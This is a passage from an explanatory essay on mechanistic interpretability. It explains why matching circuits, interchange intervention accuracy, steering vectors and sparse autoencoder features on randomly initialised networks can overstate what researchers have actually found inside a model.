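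Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique. If two circuits make the same predictions and support the same interventions, a developer can use either one to fix the model. This is reasonable when the goal is to control a behaviour, as long as the circuits also agree on the inputs where the fix has to work. But reproducing the output isn't enough to show that one particular circuit is how the model reached its answer. To show that, a researcher has to look for an intervention on which the rival circuits differ.

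### An algorithm that fits anything

Researchers often test whether a network follows a particular algorithm by matching parts of the network to the algorithm's variables. For the Dallas question, the variable might be "which state". They run the network on one question about Dallas and another about Oakland, copy the activity of the part that supposedly represents the state from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The fraction of swaps in which the answer matches the prediction is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

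First, however, they need a mapping from activations to variables. This mapping is usually linear, so that "which state" corresponds to a few directions, but the general definition doesn't require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, any network can match any algorithm. On the Mary and John task, they found mappings that reached 100% accuracy even for language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

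This is possible because a flexible mapping can carry out the algorithm itself. If every prompt produces a slightly different activation, the mapping can identify the prompt from its activation, compute what the algorithm would do, and write back whichever activation leads to the required answer. The network's only contribution is to give different prompts different activations.

So we can't interpret a perfect score without knowing how powerful the mapping was. The result doesn't undermine the experiment that swapped Texas for California, because the researchers used feature directions they had already found and labelled, rather than training a mapping to make the swap succeed. Researchers can guard against an overly powerful mapping by allowing only linear ones and checking that the same procedure fails on a network with random weights.

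But that safeguard depends on models representing concepts as directions, and *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives reason to doubt that they do. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that made a model do four different tasks when added at four different strengths. If a direction represented one concept, adding more of it should only strengthen that concept. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered a model towards one task but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary features do. But they show that a direction's effect can change with its strength and with the other directions added alongside it. An intervention much stronger than a feature's normal activation may therefore test something other than the feature, and the known-answer experiments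 in Claude 3.5 Haiku needed interventions that strong.

Researchers may miss mechanisms that don't use simple directions if they restrict the mapping, but they may find mechanisms that aren't there if they relax the restriction. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a mapping should be.

### Features in a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the check with random weights to sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on transformers that had not been trained, then used a language model to describe the features and score how well the descriptions fitted. The scores were similar to those for trained transformers across layers and model sizes.

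A network with random weights still receives ordinary text. It gives "banana" a different vector from "Paris", and its random layers needn't destroy that difference. An autoencoder can then find a unit that is active on "banana", and "the word banana" will be an accurate description of it. The unit reflects a difference in the text, so it isn't evidence of anything the network has learned.

A high interpretability score is therefore not evidence that a feature plays a part in the model's computation. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing their features with those from a random network and focusing on those a random network wouldn't have. A "known answer" feature, which responds to many unrelated names depending on whether the model has learned about them, is a better candidate than a feature for a single word. Changing a feature and checking how the output changes is a stronger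 safeguard. No feature in a random network can reliably change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", because the network doesn't produce sensible answers in the first place.

The same caution applies to neurons. If a neuron in a random network happens to respond to one word, it could do well at distinguishing passages with that word from random text. Goodfire's descriptions reached 95% on that test. The neuron could not pass the test in which 73% of the damage was repaired, because switching off a neuron in a network that predicts nothing does no damage.
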